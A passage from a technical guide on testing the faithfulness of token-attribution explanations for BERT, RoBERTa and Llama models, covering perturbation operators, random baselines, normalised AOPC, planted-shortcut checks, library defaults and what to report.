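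The random sets are worth the extra computation. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw scores with win rates against random sets in 120 tests of the reasoning steps that models write before an answer. They counted a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 per cent as favourable. The two measures disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. The number of disagreements depends on the thresholds, but in some cases the measures would disagree under almost any threshold. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task but a win rate of only 20 per cent.

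### Comparing scores between models

Suppose the average comprehensiveness is 0.50 for BERT under masking and 0.35 for Llama under deletion. The models may rely on different numbers of words, and masking and deletion remove different information, so the difference of 0.15 doesn't mean that BERT's explanations are more faithful. The range of possible scores also differs. If the best possible explanations would score 0.80 on BERT and 0.40 on Llama, Llama's explanations are closer to the highest score they could get.

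Using the same operator on both models doesn't solve the problem. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by replacing tokens with the unknown-word token, in the order given by Integrated Gradients, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 per cent minus the average share of tokens replaced, so a higher score means the label changed sooner. Macro F1 measures how well the classifiers perform on complete texts, giving each label equal weight.

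| Dataset | Macro F1, BERT | Macro F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. A comment whose label never changes scores zero, which lowers RoBERTa's average because its predictions rarely changed. Excluding those comments reverses the order, with an average fidelity of about 84 per cent for RoBERTa and 33 per cent for BERT.

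The remaining comments probably differ in kind between the two models. If RoBERTa labels blank text harmless, its label changes mainly on toxic comments that lose a few offensive words. If BERT labels blank text toxic, its label changes mainly on harmless comments that have lost most of their words. Reporting the scores separately for each predicted label would show this difference.

Crothers and colleagues also point out that removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't normally make it toxic, so a low fidelity score may reflect a desirable kind of robustness. When they trained BERT further on adversarial examples, which are texts altered to fool a classifier, its fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the type of attack. They advise against using fidelity scores to rank models by interpretability, and propose calling the property they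 measure "sensitivity to iterative masking".

The tester can still compare how the attribution methods rank on each model, without subtracting one model's scores from the other's.

### What normalisation repairs

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for the range of possible scores. The paper calculates AOPC as the average fall in the model's output as tokens are removed one by one. It illustrates the need for this adjustment with two simple models that each add up four numbers. The perfect explanation is known for both models, because it ranks the numbers by size.

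| | Contributions, largest first | Average fall, perfect explanation | Average fall, worst explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Model 2's explanation scores higher only because that model relies on fewer inputs. The normalised score is

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

where $A$ is the explanation's average fall, and $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest averages that any removal order gives for that model and text. Both perfect explanations now score 1.

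Real models also differ in their limits. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be high for the first model and low for the second. Normalisation often changed the ranking of models, but it mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within each model. On a single text it can't change that order, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every method's score. A tester comparing methods on one model can usually skip normalisation.

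Normalisation doesn't correct for the effect of the operator. Edin and colleagues used the mask token for the BERT-type models and the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, so their GPT-2 scores still depend on how the model responds to a document boundary. The upper limit can also be misleading. The search for the order that lowers the output most may find odd texts that confuse the model instead of the words it relied on, which would make a faithful explanation seem far from ideal.

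Scores may therefore still differ between models for reasons unrelated to the explanations. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the attribution methods' assumptions less well, but the gap might instead arise because RoBERTa responds differently to masks.

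Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, beam search can be used instead, keeping the best few partial orders at each step. With $B$ partial orders and $N$ tokens, the search takes about $BN^2$ model runs. Keeping five partial orders was enough on most datasets, and a 512-token text then took about ten minutes on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 500 such texts would take about 83 hours. AG News needed 1,000 partial orders, which means about 1.4 million runs for a 37-word article.

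### Planting a shortcut

A check with a known answer can help when operators disagree. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut, such as an invented token that always appears with one label. They enlarged each training set by 20 per cent with copies of real texts, adding the shortcut to the copies and setting the labels to match.

The BERT models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on test texts that contained it, compared with only 50 per cent for models trained without it. This confirmed that the models used the shortcut, since the other words could not explain the high accuracy. Performance on ordinary texts barely changed.

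An attribution method passes if it ranks the shortcut tokens first. Bastings and colleagues ran LIME with three operators on BERT, using 3,000 altered copies of each text. The table gives the share of shortcut tokens that LIME placed at the top of its ranking. In the "token in context" task, one invented token determines the label only if another is also present.

| LIME's operator | Average over nine tasks | Token in context, SST-2 |
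|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mask token | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Deletion | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The unknown-word token did best, even though BERT's pretraining uses the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the model learns about unknown words during fine-tuning, but not about masks. Each result comes from a single trained model, so the small differences between averages may be noise.

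These results are about operators used inside an attribution method, but a tester can use the same models to evaluate the operator in a perturbation test. The tester scores one explanation that ranks the shortcut first and another that ranks ordinary words first. With a good operator, the shortcut explanation should score better on nearly every text.

The shortcut should replace an existing word, because deleting an inserted token restores the original text and gives deletion an unfair advantage. It should also contradict the rest of the review, because removing a shortcut for "positive" from a positive review may not change the prediction even if the model used it. Bastings and colleagues also made test sets in which the shortcut reversed the original label, which would suit this purpose.

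The result applies most directly to the specially trained model. It may not hold for an off-the-shelf Llama, because fine-tuning can change how a model responds to altered text. The tester could instead put a rule in the prompt, such as "label any review that mentions a zebra as positive", and check that the model nearly always follows it. This leaves the model unchanged, but the model may process an explicit rule differently from ordinary evidence.

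### Software defaults

Explanation software may choose an operator without the user noticing. According to its documentation, SHAP, a library that estimates each token's average contribution to the output, uses the tokeniser's mask token if there is one and an ellipsis ("…") if there isn't. The ellipsis suggests hesitation or omitted text. BERT's mask token is trained, but SHAP would also use an untrained one if an autoregressive model's tokeniser included it. SHAP can also merge neighbouring masks into one, which changes the length of the input.

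Whether LIME deletes or replaces tokens depends on its settings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes it as often deleting them, but according to a user's code comment in a bug report (smbslt3, in *Excessive Duplicated Sentences in LIME Text Output*), it replaces them with the string "UNKWORDZ" by default. A comment is weak evidence, so the tester should check the installed version. If the comment is right, BERT and Llama both get an invented word by default, whether or not the model has a mask token.

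Captum, a library for PyTorch models, lets users choose the replacement for a token. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) recommend natural alternatives, such as replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", and warn that deletion or padding may produce unnatural inputs. They don't specify what Captum uses when the user provides no replacement. Inseq builds on Captum's attribution methods and focuses mainly on gradients, so its users should check the baseline for each method. With either library, it is safest to set the replacement explicitly and print the altered input.

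### What to report

- The model's exact version, any fine-tuning, the prompt, and its accuracy on complete texts.
- The question and the main operator, with a note of whether the tester chose them before seeing the results.
- The exact replacement token, or for deletion, whether the tester renumbered positions and ran the tokeniser again.
- The operator inside the attribution method. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, for example, includes a masking step whose formula refers only to "a chosen scheme".
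- The tokens that the test could not remove.
- The score's formula, whether higher is better, and the share of tokens removed.
- Accuracy after random removal and the results of the other checks on altered text.
- The explanation's score, the random score and the win rate for each operator, with confidence intervals and the treatment of ties.
- Separate results for each predicted label.
- The number of texts and random sets, the software versions, and a few altered texts.

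### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal changes the output almost as much as the explanation does | The operator disturbs the model, or the model relies on many words | Remove fewer tokens and compare accuracy under both operators |
| The win rate is far below 50 per cent | Ties count as losses, or the ranking is reversed | Count ties as half a win and test the lowest-ranked tokens |
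| Comprehensiveness is often negative | The removed words opposed the label, or blanks favour it | Check the signs of the scores and run the model on blank text |
| Heavily altered texts nearly all get the same label | The model has a default label for blank text | Report each label separately and remove fewer tokens |
| Many altered texts fail MaSF or exceed the likelihood threshold | The inputs are out-of-distribution | Lower the level of removal or change the operator |
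| A method wins only under the operator it uses itself | The explanation and the test share an operator | Use a different operator for the test |
| The label's raw probability falls but its share does not | The model is more likely to answer with other words | Report both figures and check the prompt |
| The remaining tokens differ from the originals | The tokeniser split the shortened text differently | Delete whole words with their leading spaces |
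| Altered texts contain an unexpected ellipsis or invented word | The software used its default replacement | Set the operator explicitly and repeat the test |
| Two operators rank the methods differently | They remove different information or have different faults | Report both rankings and run a planted-shortcut check |
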